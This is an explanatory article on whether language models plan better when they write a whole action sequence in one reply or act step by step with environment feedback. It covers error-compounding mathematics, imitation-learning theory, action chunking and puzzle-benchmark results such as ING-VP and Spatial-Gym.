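# Single-step versus multi-step prompting for planning with language models: when going step by step helps and when it hurts

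## The two ways of asking a model for a plan

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt this from a description in ordinary words, and there are two main ways to ask them. In one-response planning, the model writes the complete action sequence in a single reply, before any action is carried out. In stepwise interaction, the model gives one action or a few, the environment (such as a game program or a robot) carries them out and shows the result, and the model then gets another request. Researchers have compared the two on mazes, board puzzles, tool use and robot tasks, and found that going step by step helps some models on some tasks but hurts performance in other cases.

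Papers use different names for the two formats. One-response planning is also called single-step, one-step, single-shot or direct prompting, and stepwise interaction is also called multi-step, multi-turn or agentic prompting. Some papers reverse the terms. In *m&m's* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, "multi-step planning" means writing the whole plan at once, and "step-by-step" means predicting one step at a time. Readers can identify the format in any study by checking how much of the plan the model had to submit before the first action took effect.

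### A maze of four moves

Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, define a planning problem by five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, an initial state and a set of goal states. A state is the full situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. The transition function gives the state that follows when someone takes action a in state s. A plan is a list of actions a₀, a₁, and so on, and it is correct if applying the rule sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) over and over, from the initial state, ends in a goal state. A small maze has all five:

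```
S . .
+ . +
. . X
```

S marks the player, X the exit, + a wall and a dot open floor. There are seven states, one for each cell the player can stand in, and four actions: left, right, up and down (L, R, U, D). The transition function moves the player one cell, or leaves the player in place if a wall or the edge blocks the move. The shortest plan is right, down, down, right.

A one-response prompt shows this drawing, explains the symbols and ends with "Write all the moves that take S to X." A correct reply is "RDDR", and a program replays the four letters to check whether they reach the exit. A stepwise prompt shows the same drawing but ends with "Write your next move only." The reply is "R". The program moves S one cell to the right and sends the redrawn maze with the same request. It repeats this after each move, getting "D", "D" and "R". This takes four turns, each consisting of one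 request and its reply, instead of the single turn needed for the one-response prompt.

*ING-VP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six puzzle games, uses maze prompts very close to these. The one-response prompt gives "DDRRRULL" as a sample answer, while the stepwise prompt asks for a single letter and tells the model to "not output anything else". Other designs fall in between. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GridProbe, a benchmark in which the model may send up to three moves per turn before it sees the updated board.

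The two formats differ once the model makes a mistake. Suppose it starts by moving right twice. A one-response plan of "RRDD" puts the player in the top right corner, a dead end, and the two downward moves then run into a wall. In the stepwise format, the next request shows S in that corner, and the model can answer "L" and carry on to the exit, two moves late. This is re-planning, or revising the rest of a plan after seeing what earlier actions did, and it is the main reason to expect stepwise interaction to do better. The feedback can come too late in Sokoban, the other game in GridProbe, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two other effects complicate the comparison. The chance of a flawless run falls as the number of steps grows (error compounding), and models tend to make more mistakes when their input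 contains their own earlier ones (self-conditioning).

### Steps of thought and steps of action

The phrase "step by step" covers several practices, and only one of them involves an environment. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. For the maze, a model might write that it starts in the top left, that moving right brings it to the top middle, that the cell below is open, and so on, before giving "RDDR". Each position is the model's own prediction, so if it mistakes a wall for floor, nothing outside the reply corrects the error. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore still one-response planning, however many steps the reasoning has.

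A program can also call the model several times without any environment. Least-to-most prompting splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps and then judge which look promising. Aghzal and colleagues treat such methods separately from those that carry out a plan and adjust it to external feedback. These methods may call the model many times, but they never run the maze program, and any judgment of a step comes from a model that may repeat the original misreading.

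Interaction with a model is stepwise when something outside the model reports what an action did. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formally separates actions from reasoning by letting a model produce either an action from the environment's set A or free text from L, the space of language, which the paper calls a thought. A thought is added to the model's input and can shape later actions, but it doesn't change the environment, so the model receives no observation in return.

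A model may also consider several plans before giving a single response. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long private working-out before it answers, may try a route through the maze, find it blocked and start again before it writes "RDDR". In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), such models proposed about eight candidate answers per working-out on average. About 87% of the time, the candidates were all the same answer, which suggests the models were rechecking more than searching. The questions came from mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the count for mazes may differ. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking, and found fewer of them in correct workings than in incorrect ones. That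 may only mean that models backtrack more on hard questions.

A model that replies one step at a time can still plan several steps ahead. In an example from *Dyna-Mind* (2025), the model simulates ahead, writes the plan "down, left, down, right" and submits only "down". A model can think four moves ahead in either format, but the formats differ in how many of those moves it must commit to.

Control engineering has older terms for these two approaches. In open-loop control, all actions follow from the first observation, while in closed-loop control, later actions depend on what has happened since. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to language-model agents. By its definitions, one-response planning is open-loop and stepwise interaction is closed-loop. Roboticists also use the term "control horizon", which *Using Language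 Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of actions the system executes before the model plans again. This makes the choice between the two formats a matter of degree.

### Where the formats came from

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tested whole plans on problems like those in planning competitions. Each prompt described the allowed actions, the initial state and the goal. The model replied with a complete plan, and a verifier, a program that checks a plan against the rules, passed or failed it. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack three to five coloured blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems with one worked example in the prompt. It solved 214 when the researchers also had it write out the state before and after every action, so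 chain-of-thought barely helped. Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 succeeded. When the researchers renamed the actions, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", GPT-4 solved 26 of 600, though the logic of the problems was unchanged. The researchers took this drop as a sign that the model was pattern matching.

Those scores are now out of date. In GridProbe, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solve most Sokoban levels in one response. The set-up has stayed the same, though. The model receives a full description of the problem and returns a full plan, which is then checked mechanically.

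ReAct set the pattern for the multi-step format. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples that alternated thoughts, actions and observations. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. But the prompting comparison on ALFWorld was between thoughts with actions and actions alone. Both are stepwise, so the comparison can't show whether a whole plan in one reply would have done worse. The question-answering tests did include a one-response condition, plain chain-of-thought, and the results were mixed. Looking things up in Wikipedia between thoughts scored higher on the fact-checking test Fever (60.9% to 56.3%) but lower on HotpotQA (27.4% to 29.4%), whose questions need facts from two or more articles. One failure peculiar to the interactive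 format was that the model could get stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, not to the alternation of reasoning and acting. ReAct's results are therefore weak evidence for the stepwise format it introduced.

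### Six things that change with the format

Asking for one move instead of a whole plan sounds like a single change. In practice, studies that switch format usually change six things together:

1. the information the model gets
2. the computation it may spend
3. the output format, often with a list of legal moves
4. the chance to undo or retry
5. the rule that ends an episode, meaning one attempt at a task
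6. the history that stays in the model's input

A gap between two scores could come from any of these, so the list is the yardstick for every study discussed below.

How much information the feedback adds depends on the task. The four-move maze is in full view and nothing in it happens by chance, so the model could have worked out each redrawn board from the first drawing. Redrawing the board only saves the model from having to keep track of the changes. In other tasks, some facts are hidden until someone acts. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A fixed plan must commit to one side, while a closed-loop planner can go in and take whichever is open. Wang and colleagues point out that even a correct plan can fail when a robot executes it, and that the surroundings can change. It is unsurprising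 when stepwise prompting wins on tasks like these, and the win is weak evidence about planning skill because nobody could have written a reliable plan in advance.

Extra turns also bring extra computation. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same path-drawing puzzles in both formats. The models wrote up to five times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when they went step by step, and up to ten times as many when they could also take moves back. But going step by step can also reduce reasoning. The ING-VP instruction to output one letter and nothing else leaves no room to reason for a model that can't do so privately, while the one-response maze prompt has no such restriction.

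The output format can determine the result regardless of how well the model plans. In their stepwise version, Kaesberg and colleagues offer the model only legal moves, so it cannot draw a path that crosses itself or breaks off. Their one-response version allows such paths, and formatting errors caused over half of the failures there. A list of legal moves can also raise scores by itself. In *PuzzlePlex* (2025), adding one to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on the normal version of a puzzle called SudoKill from 0.10 to 0.70.

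Step-by-step setups often also let the model retry. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares a "Direct Ask" of one call with an "Agentic" mode in which the model has tools to make a move, check the board and reset the puzzle. A better agentic score could come as much from checking and starting over as from taking the moves one at a time. Kaesberg and colleagues address this by running the stepwise format twice, with and without the option to undo.

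Studies also differ in when they end an attempt. For GridProbe, Zhang and colleagues allow three times as many moves as the reference solution needs, and end an interactive episode early if a solver proves the level can no longer be won. Kaesberg and colleagues stop at 100 steps. An agentic run in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* continues until the model solves the puzzle or gives up. A looser limit can let more attempts succeed through aimless moves. Under GridProbe's rule, purely random moves solved about 7% of the mazes.

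The history consists of the earlier moves, replies and observations that the model sees again at each turn. A one-response plan starts with none. When the whole board is visible, the current state is enough to choose the next move, as Li and colleagues note, so a study can drop the history without hiding anything the model needs. When part of the situation is hidden, the history may be the only record of it. Removing the history can raise or lower a score. In *PuzzlePlex*, doing so raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.00 to 0.90 on the normal version of a puzzle called TidyTower and lowered it from 0.10 to 0.00 on SudoKill. Studies also tend to change something else along with the history. For three of the ING-VP games, Zhang and colleagues offered an undo option only in the version that kept the history. In *Reason to Play* (2026), one condition copies the model's earlier reasoning into later turns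 and another keeps only the actions, but the second also switches off the model's reasoning mode.

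## What probability theory predicts about errors in each format

A single wrong move can spoil a plan of several hundred, so a model that is right almost every time may still do badly on long puzzles. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put numbers on this. Let p be the chance that the model gets any one step right. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. To find how long a task the model can complete at a chosen success rate s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms, so that t × ln(p) = ln(s). The solution for t is the horizon length:

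H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate s of one half, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has a horizon of about 693. When step accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because a gain that looks negligible on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

The Tower of Hanoi illustrates how small error rates compound over many moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless solution is 0.99²⁵⁵, or about 8%. At 99.9%, it is about 77%. A model needs 99.73% accuracy per move to have a 50% chance of a flawless solution.

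The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects an error. If the first assumption is false, the true success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If half of a model's attempts follow the correct rule for the puzzle without error and the other half have a step accuracy of 98%, the average is still 99%, but about 50% of attempts succeed instead of 8%, because the errors are concentrated in the attempts that fail anyway. If accuracy falls during a run, as Sinha and colleagues found, an estimate based on the early steps will be too high.

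### When the model can undo a mistake

Dropping the second assumption is what gives stepwise interaction its chance. Suppose that after each wrong move the model sees the new board and, with probability r, recognises the mistake and takes the move back. It then stands where it stood before and tries again. Call q the chance of eventually getting past the step. Either the first try is right (probability p), or it is wrong, the model undoes it, and everything starts over (probability (1 − p) × r, followed by another chance q). So q = p + (1 − p)rq, and solving for q gives

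q = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

Over t steps, the success rate is qᵗ. The table applies this formula to the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, using values of p and r that are illustrative, not measured.

| Accuracy per move (p) | No recovery | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% | 77% |
| 0.97 | 0.04% | 2% | 46% |

A model with 99% accuracy per step that catches nine in ten of its mistakes succeeds as often as a model with 99.9% accuracy and no feedback. But switching format can change the accuracy p as well as the share of mistakes caught, r. If going step by step lowers accuracy from 99% to 97%, perhaps because the prompt leaves no room for reasoning, and the model catches only half its mistakes, it succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 8% when it writes the whole plan at once.

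The break-even point follows from setting q equal to the one-response accuracy. Write p₁ for accuracy in one response and p₂ for accuracy step by step, where p₂ is the lower of the two. Stepwise interaction wins if

r > (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₂))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 / (0.99 × 0.03), or about 0.67. When errors are rare, if going step by step triples the error rate, the model has to recover from at least roughly two thirds of its errors to match single-step prompting. If p₂ equals p₁, any recovery makes going step by step better.

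This calculation ignores the turns used to undo moves, including correct moves undone by mistake, which matter when the test has a step limit. Some mistakes also can't be undone. Every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi is reversible, but a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban stays there, so r is zero for that move even if the model correctly identifies its error. A reasoning model that checks its working before it replies gets some of the benefit of recovery without any feedback, and the calculation includes that benefit in p₁.

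Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while before the model repairs them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a two-state model in which a run is either on track or off track, and an off-track run has some chance of returning at every step. If a run leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, the chance of being on track settles near 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), about 91%, no matter how long the run is. This figure suits tasks where only the final position counts, such as reaching a maze exit, but not tests that require every move to be correct. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to real success rates to see which one matches.

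### Why feedback cannot hurt an ideal planner

In control theory, a policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far. A fixed plan is a policy that takes the same actions in the same order whatever it observes. A stepwise planner can follow any fixed plan, so the best stepwise policy does at least as well as the best fixed plan. The 2% in the example may therefore seem odd, since the stepwise model had more information than the one that wrote its plan before seeing any results.

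An ideal solver can do better with the multi-step format only when observations add information it didn't already have. In a fully visible puzzle with known rules and no chance events, such as the four-move maze, the solver learns nothing new from feedback, so the two formats tie. Feedback can help when facts are hidden, as with the obstacle that blocks either the left or the right passage. If both sides are equally likely to be blocked and the player can't turn back, a fixed plan succeeds half the time, while a player who can look first always succeeds. With ten such obstacles in a row, the fixed plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while the player who looks first still always succeeds.

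The argument that a stepwise planner can always copy a fixed plan assumes that both formats have the same allowances. The planner may be unable to copy the plan if looking uses up a move and the move limit is tight, or if the model can reason in the one-response format but not in the stepwise one. The argument also concerns the best possible policy, which a language model may not follow. So when stepwise prompting lowers a score, the cause is the model or the test setup, not the feedback itself. The same is true of a gain in a fully visible puzzle, where the model was probably losing track of the position, or it benefited from something else that changed along with the format.

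### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version of the pᵗ formula concerns tokens instead of moves. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On his slide, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview that same month, however, he described the independence of errors as "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

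Under the formula, an error rate of 0.1% per token would make about half of 700-token answers wrong, and a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models write workings of that length and still reach correct answers, so at least one of the formula's assumptions fails for them. The false assumption is probably that later tokens can't correct earlier errors. A model can write a wrong intermediate result and correct it two sentences later.

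Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack a different assumption, that every token carries the same risk. They argue that errors concentrate at a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, while local grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. Their formula has two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

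Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate of the others, approaches zero as context builds up. The reliability of long answers then depends on how k grows with the answer's length, n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decline. If k grows like the square root of n, reliability falls faster than a power of n but slower than an exponential. Reliability levels off if k stops growing.

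Arbuzov and colleagues have stronger evidence that key tokens are few than that their number grows slowly with length. The studies they collect estimate that key tokens make up roughly 5% to 10% of a text. If that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n, and accuracy still declines exponentially, only ten to twenty times slower. For example, suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and errors occur only on key tokens, at a rate of 1%. If 9% of the tokens are key, about one answer in 8,500 is correct. If the number of key tokens is instead the square root of 10,000, or 100, about 37% of answers are correct. The slower growth is a hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation", with its quantities not yet measured together on any one benchmark.

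The reply applies less well to planning than to prose. Many words in an essay hardly matter, but every letter in an answer such as "RDDR" is a decision. A plan for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has 255 decisions, and k grows in proportion to the length of the solution, which brings the estimate back to pᵗ. The reply does apply to the reasoning written before the plan, where more of the words hardly matter.

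Neither side of this dispute favours one format over the other. A stepwise model also writes one token at a time, and often writes more tokens in total. Unlike a single-step model, it receives text from the environment between its replies, and this text gives the true position even when the model's own account of it is wrong.

### Learners that leave the expert's path

So far, each mistake has affected only one step. A mistake can do more damage if it makes later mistakes more likely, a problem that researchers in imitation learning were studying years before ChatGPT appeared. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations from an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered.

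*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a learner is trained to imitate an expert, the number of extra mistakes it makes can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) puts the bound at T²ε mistakes over T steps for a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road in a driving task, where its training gives no guidance and it may fail at every remaining step. There are T possible moments for the first mistake and up to T failures after each, so the total is of order T × T × ε.

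The bound is tight, meaning that some problems are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction and give an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. Over 255 outputs, a learner with a 0.1% error rate makes about a quarter of a mistake on average if it is always given the correct previous output. If it is given its own previous output instead, the average rises to about 28 mistakes.

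The extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps if two conditions hold. The learner's error rate has to be low in the situations it reaches by itself, and its mistakes have to be recoverable. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost once the expert takes over, the extra cost is at most uTε. In the maze with four moves, stepping into the dead end adds two moves, so u is 2 for that mistake. In Sokoban, one push can make the level unsolvable. To meet the first condition, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and add the answers to the training data.

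Later theory suggests that the quadratic bound may not be inevitable for language models. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for training language models on text. They found that if the model is flexible enough to represent the expert and the task's total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the model and the expert did not widen as the tasks got longer.

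The growth returns when the model cannot represent its target exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary next-token training can then produce an error that exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that reduces this factor to the square root of the length for a simplified class of models with two possible tokens. It also proves, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that no efficient algorithm restricted to models in that class can do better in general.

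All these theorems compare a trained learner with the expert that supplied its data. A chatbot solving a maze usually hasn't learned from an expert in that maze, so the exponents do not transfer, and T²ε does not predict its score. The mechanism may still transfer, because written puzzle solutions mostly show good moves from sensible positions, and a model that has made several bad moves reaches a board position and move history that resemble few of those examples. Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, since it trains reasoning models on their own attempts, including their mistakes.

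### Committing to several actions at once

If errors grow because a model reacts to its own mistakes, reacting less often might help. Roboticists call this action chunking. The controller predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it observes again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The result requires the physical system to be stable, meaning that if two copies of it start slightly apart and receive the same actions, the gap between them is multiplied by some factor below 1 at each step. If the factor is 0.8, about a tenth of the gap remains after ten steps.

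Even in such a system, a learned controller that responds at every step can turn a small deviation into a larger one by overcorrecting. Executing a chunk of actions gives the deviation time to fade before the controller responds. With long enough chunks, the total error along the path stays within a constant multiple of the controller's error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The guarantee requires running each chunk without interruption, so it doesn't cover a controller that predicts ten actions but executes only one before predicting again. It also doesn't hold in unstable systems, which is why Zhang and colleagues say chunking is "not a silver bullet".

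In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the benefit to the later actions in a chunk relying on an old observation, from when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations. They proved that the error of a controller that decides afresh at every step can, in the worst case, grow like 2^H over H steps, while chunks of k actions keep the growth to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps, that is about a million against 121 with chunks of ten. A controller that chooses a single action at each step from an observation k steps old has the same bound as the chunked one, so making fewer decisions can't be the reason for the improvement. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks, the ordinary single-step controller succeeded 69% of the time, the chunked one 89% and the delayed one 94%. But delay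 doesn't explain all of the benefit of chunking. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, the single-step controller succeeded 28% of the time, the chunked one 75% and the delayed one 52%.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how often tasks meet the stability condition by adding a small error to one action in simulated robot tasks and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Across twelve tasks, the deviation clearly shrank in few states. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, and among the rest it grew more often than it shrank. Letting the controller re-plan after the error seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. These results equally undercut the theory's main assumption and the hope that frequent re-planning will correct errors by default.

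Few board puzzles have damping like this. In the maze, "RDDDR" still reaches the exit because the bottom edge blocks the extra downward move, but a disk on the wrong peg stays there until someone moves it. The stability theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that committing to several moves will help a prompted model in a puzzle without damping. The point about old observations applies more closely to prompted models. A model that plans from the opening position starts with an input free of its own mistakes, whereas by the tenth turn the history may contain several. The comparison is imperfect because a model writing a long plan also reads the moves it has already written, and it gets no updated board that would show if one of them is wrong.

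## Head-to-head tests on short grid and board puzzles

A perfect planner would score the same on a fully visible puzzle whether it answered in one response or step by step, but language models do not. Three studies tested the same models on the same puzzles both ways, and in each study the better format depended on the model. The puzzles are short enough that compounding errors should do little harm. A model that gets 99% of its moves right completes an eight-move puzzle 92% of the time. Yet most scores were in single digits, so the models were mostly failing for other reasons.

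### ING-VP: six games of about eight moves

Zhang and colleagues built ING-VP in 2024 from six games with 50 levels each. The mazes, the Sokoban levels and the 15-puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, need at most eight moves. The Tower of Hanoi levels use five disks and four pegs, and the shortest solution takes eight moves. Each Sudoku has ten empty cells. In 8-queens, one queen is already on the chessboard, and the player has to add seven more so that none attacks another.

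Fifteen models were tested on text versions of the boards, and 13 of them were also tested on pictures. None was a reasoning model. The highest average score across all settings was 3.4%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are out of date, but several problems with the comparison recur in newer studies. The table gives the solve rates of three models, with the stepwise format run without history.

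| Model and input | All games, one response | All games, stepwise | Mazes, one response | Mazes, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 8.0% | 2.3% | 28% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pictures | 7.0% | 0.3% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, text | 4.3% | 3.3% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, pictures | 0.3% | 3.3% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 2.3% | 5.7% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, pictures | 2.7% | 1.0% | 10% | 4% |

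Claude did much better in one response than step by step, on both text and pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better step by step on text, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o on pictures. Of the 48 levels that these three models solved step by step, 46 were mazes, so the stepwise score mostly measures maze solving. On text, GPT-4o did slightly better in one response, entirely because of seven levels of 8-queens, the 15-puzzle and Sudoku. It solved ten text mazes step by step and six in one response.

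Zhang and colleagues write in one place that breaking a task into steps is unhelpful and may be counterproductive, but in another that the stepwise format improves accuracy for most models. Their scores support neither conclusion as a general rule. Stepwise interaction without history scored higher in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and input, and a single response scored higher in 16, often by only a level or two out of 300. Two of the 12 may be one result entered twice, because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which come from different companies, have identical solve rates in every game and format.

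Apart from the difference in feedback, only the one-response prompts leave room for written reasoning, which should favour that format. In the published examples, though, Claude benefited little from this because it gave its answer first and explained it afterwards.

The one-response prompt for text mazes also contains errors, at least as printed. It calls the puzzle a Tower of Hanoi and describes a red area, a green area and black walls, none of which appear in a text drawing. The stepwise prompt describes the actual symbols. If the researchers used the one-response prompt as printed, its errors could account for part of the stepwise advantage of GPT-4o and Gemini on text mazes. They can't explain GPT-4o's stepwise advantage on picture mazes (20% against 2%), where both prompts describe the maze correctly.

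Showing the models the updated board after every move helped less than might be expected, perhaps partly because of the kinds of errors they made. Zhang and colleagues sorted 555 of Claude's one-response failures by cause. On text, 58% came from misreading the prompt or the board, and 42% came from losing track of the position after a plausible start. An updated board should help a model that has lost track, but it doesn't help one that misreads the notation, because each new board uses the same notation.

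In mazes and Sokoban, Claude also favoured up and down when it wrote a whole plan, and left and right when it gave one move at a time. Even its opening moves differed, before it had received any feedback. Both prompts show the same opening board, so the wording or the request for a single move must have changed its choices.

### How one illegal move can use up an episode

Suppose a model without history tries to walk into a wall. The game ignores the move, so the board doesn't change and the next request is identical to the last one. A model that always gives its most likely reply will repeat the illegal move until the episode ends.

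In one maze, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made four correct moves, stopping four short of the exit, and then answered "up" until it reached the 50-move limit. GPT-4o started the same maze with an illegal "up", then tried "right" and reached the exit in nine moves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, the random choice among likely replies. With the same settings, Claude's answers varied less than GPT-4o's.

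A model stuck repeating an illegal move needs very little variation in its output to escape. If it repeats the move with probability x at each request, the chance that it is still stuck after k more requests is xᵏ. For 46 requests, that is 63% when x is 0.99 but less than 1% when x is 0.9. A small difference in sampling can therefore decide whether a model solves the maze, even if its planning is no better. The recovery rate r is close to zero for a model with no history and almost no randomness, even though an illegal move into a wall leaves the board unchanged and so should be the easiest mistake to recover from.

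In 8-queens on text, fewer than 2% of the stepwise moves by either Claude or GPT-4o changed the board, compared with more than 70% of the moves in their one-response plans. Over 50 moves, that is about one queen placed, followed by repeated illegal placements. In the 15-puzzle, a model can loop through legal moves, because naming the same tile twice slides it out and back. This probably explains why 92% of Claude's stepwise moves on text changed the board, yet it solved no levels.

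Adding a history of the model's moves to the prompt rarely helped, although it should break such loops by making each request different from the last. It raised the solve rate in four of the 28 combinations, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in eight. The history contained the model's own outputs but not the earlier pictures. Seeing a list of identical moves may make the model more likely to repeat the move, and Claude made the same move throughout a Tower of Hanoi episode with the history in its prompt.

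In Sokoban, Sudoku and 8-queens, models almost never used the undo option that came with the history, though they often reached positions they could recover from only by undoing moves. In the text version of 8-queens, they may not have known about the option, because the printed prompt never mentions it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to the stepwise format. With voting, the model gave ten replies at each step and the program played the most frequent one. With forced planning, the model had to write out its entire plan before giving its move, which let it reason in a way the ordinary stepwise prompt does not. They report that neither change made the stepwise format perform as well as a single response, but they give only one illustrated example and no solve rates.

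Voting seems like the wrong way to stop a loop, because picking the most common of ten replies makes the output less varied. Solve rates with forced planning on all 300 levels would have shown how much of Claude's gap came from the ban on reasoning and how much from moving one step at a time.

### Spatial-Gym: drawing a line under rules

Spatial-Gym, the path-drawing test by Kaesberg and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It lets the model reason before each move and offers only legal moves, so the model can't use up an episode on illegal ones. Its 500 test puzzles take their rules from the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a line along the edges of a grid, from a start to an exit, without crossing or retracing it. A puzzle may require the line to pass through every dot, keep stones of different colours in separate regions, or touch exactly two sides of a cell marked with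 two triangles, among other rules.

Some of these rules depend on the finished line, because the line divides the grid into regions. The program checks them when the line reaches the exit, and the attempt fails if the line runs into a dead end first. Human players, who also drew the line step by step, solved 98% of the puzzles. The eight models, all open-weight, did far worse.

| Model | One response | Stepwise | Stepwise with undo |
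|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6% | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.2% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

Kaesberg and colleagues summarise the first two columns as showing that the stepwise format raised weaker models' scores by 2.3 to 5.4 points and lowered stronger models' scores by 4.8 to 5.6. Those ranges fit five of the eight models. R1 Distill and Magistral gained less than 2.3 points, and Nemotron, which ranked third when answering in one response, barely changed.

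They describe the pattern as a trade-off between formatting and reasoning. Going step by step helps models that often fail to write out a valid path, because they no longer have to write one. But it also draws a model away from planning the whole path, which hurts models that were good at that.

The formatting half of the trade-off is well supported, but we can learn little about planning from it, because a list of legal moves helps even a player that doesn't plan. Picking legal moves at random solved 2.4% of the puzzles, and a program that took the shortest route to the exit and ignored the rules solved 6.4%. Qwen 3 0.6B rose from 0.4% to 2.7%, roughly the random score, and Magistral ended at about the same level. Of the five models that gained, only Qwen 3 32B scored higher than the program that ignored the rules.

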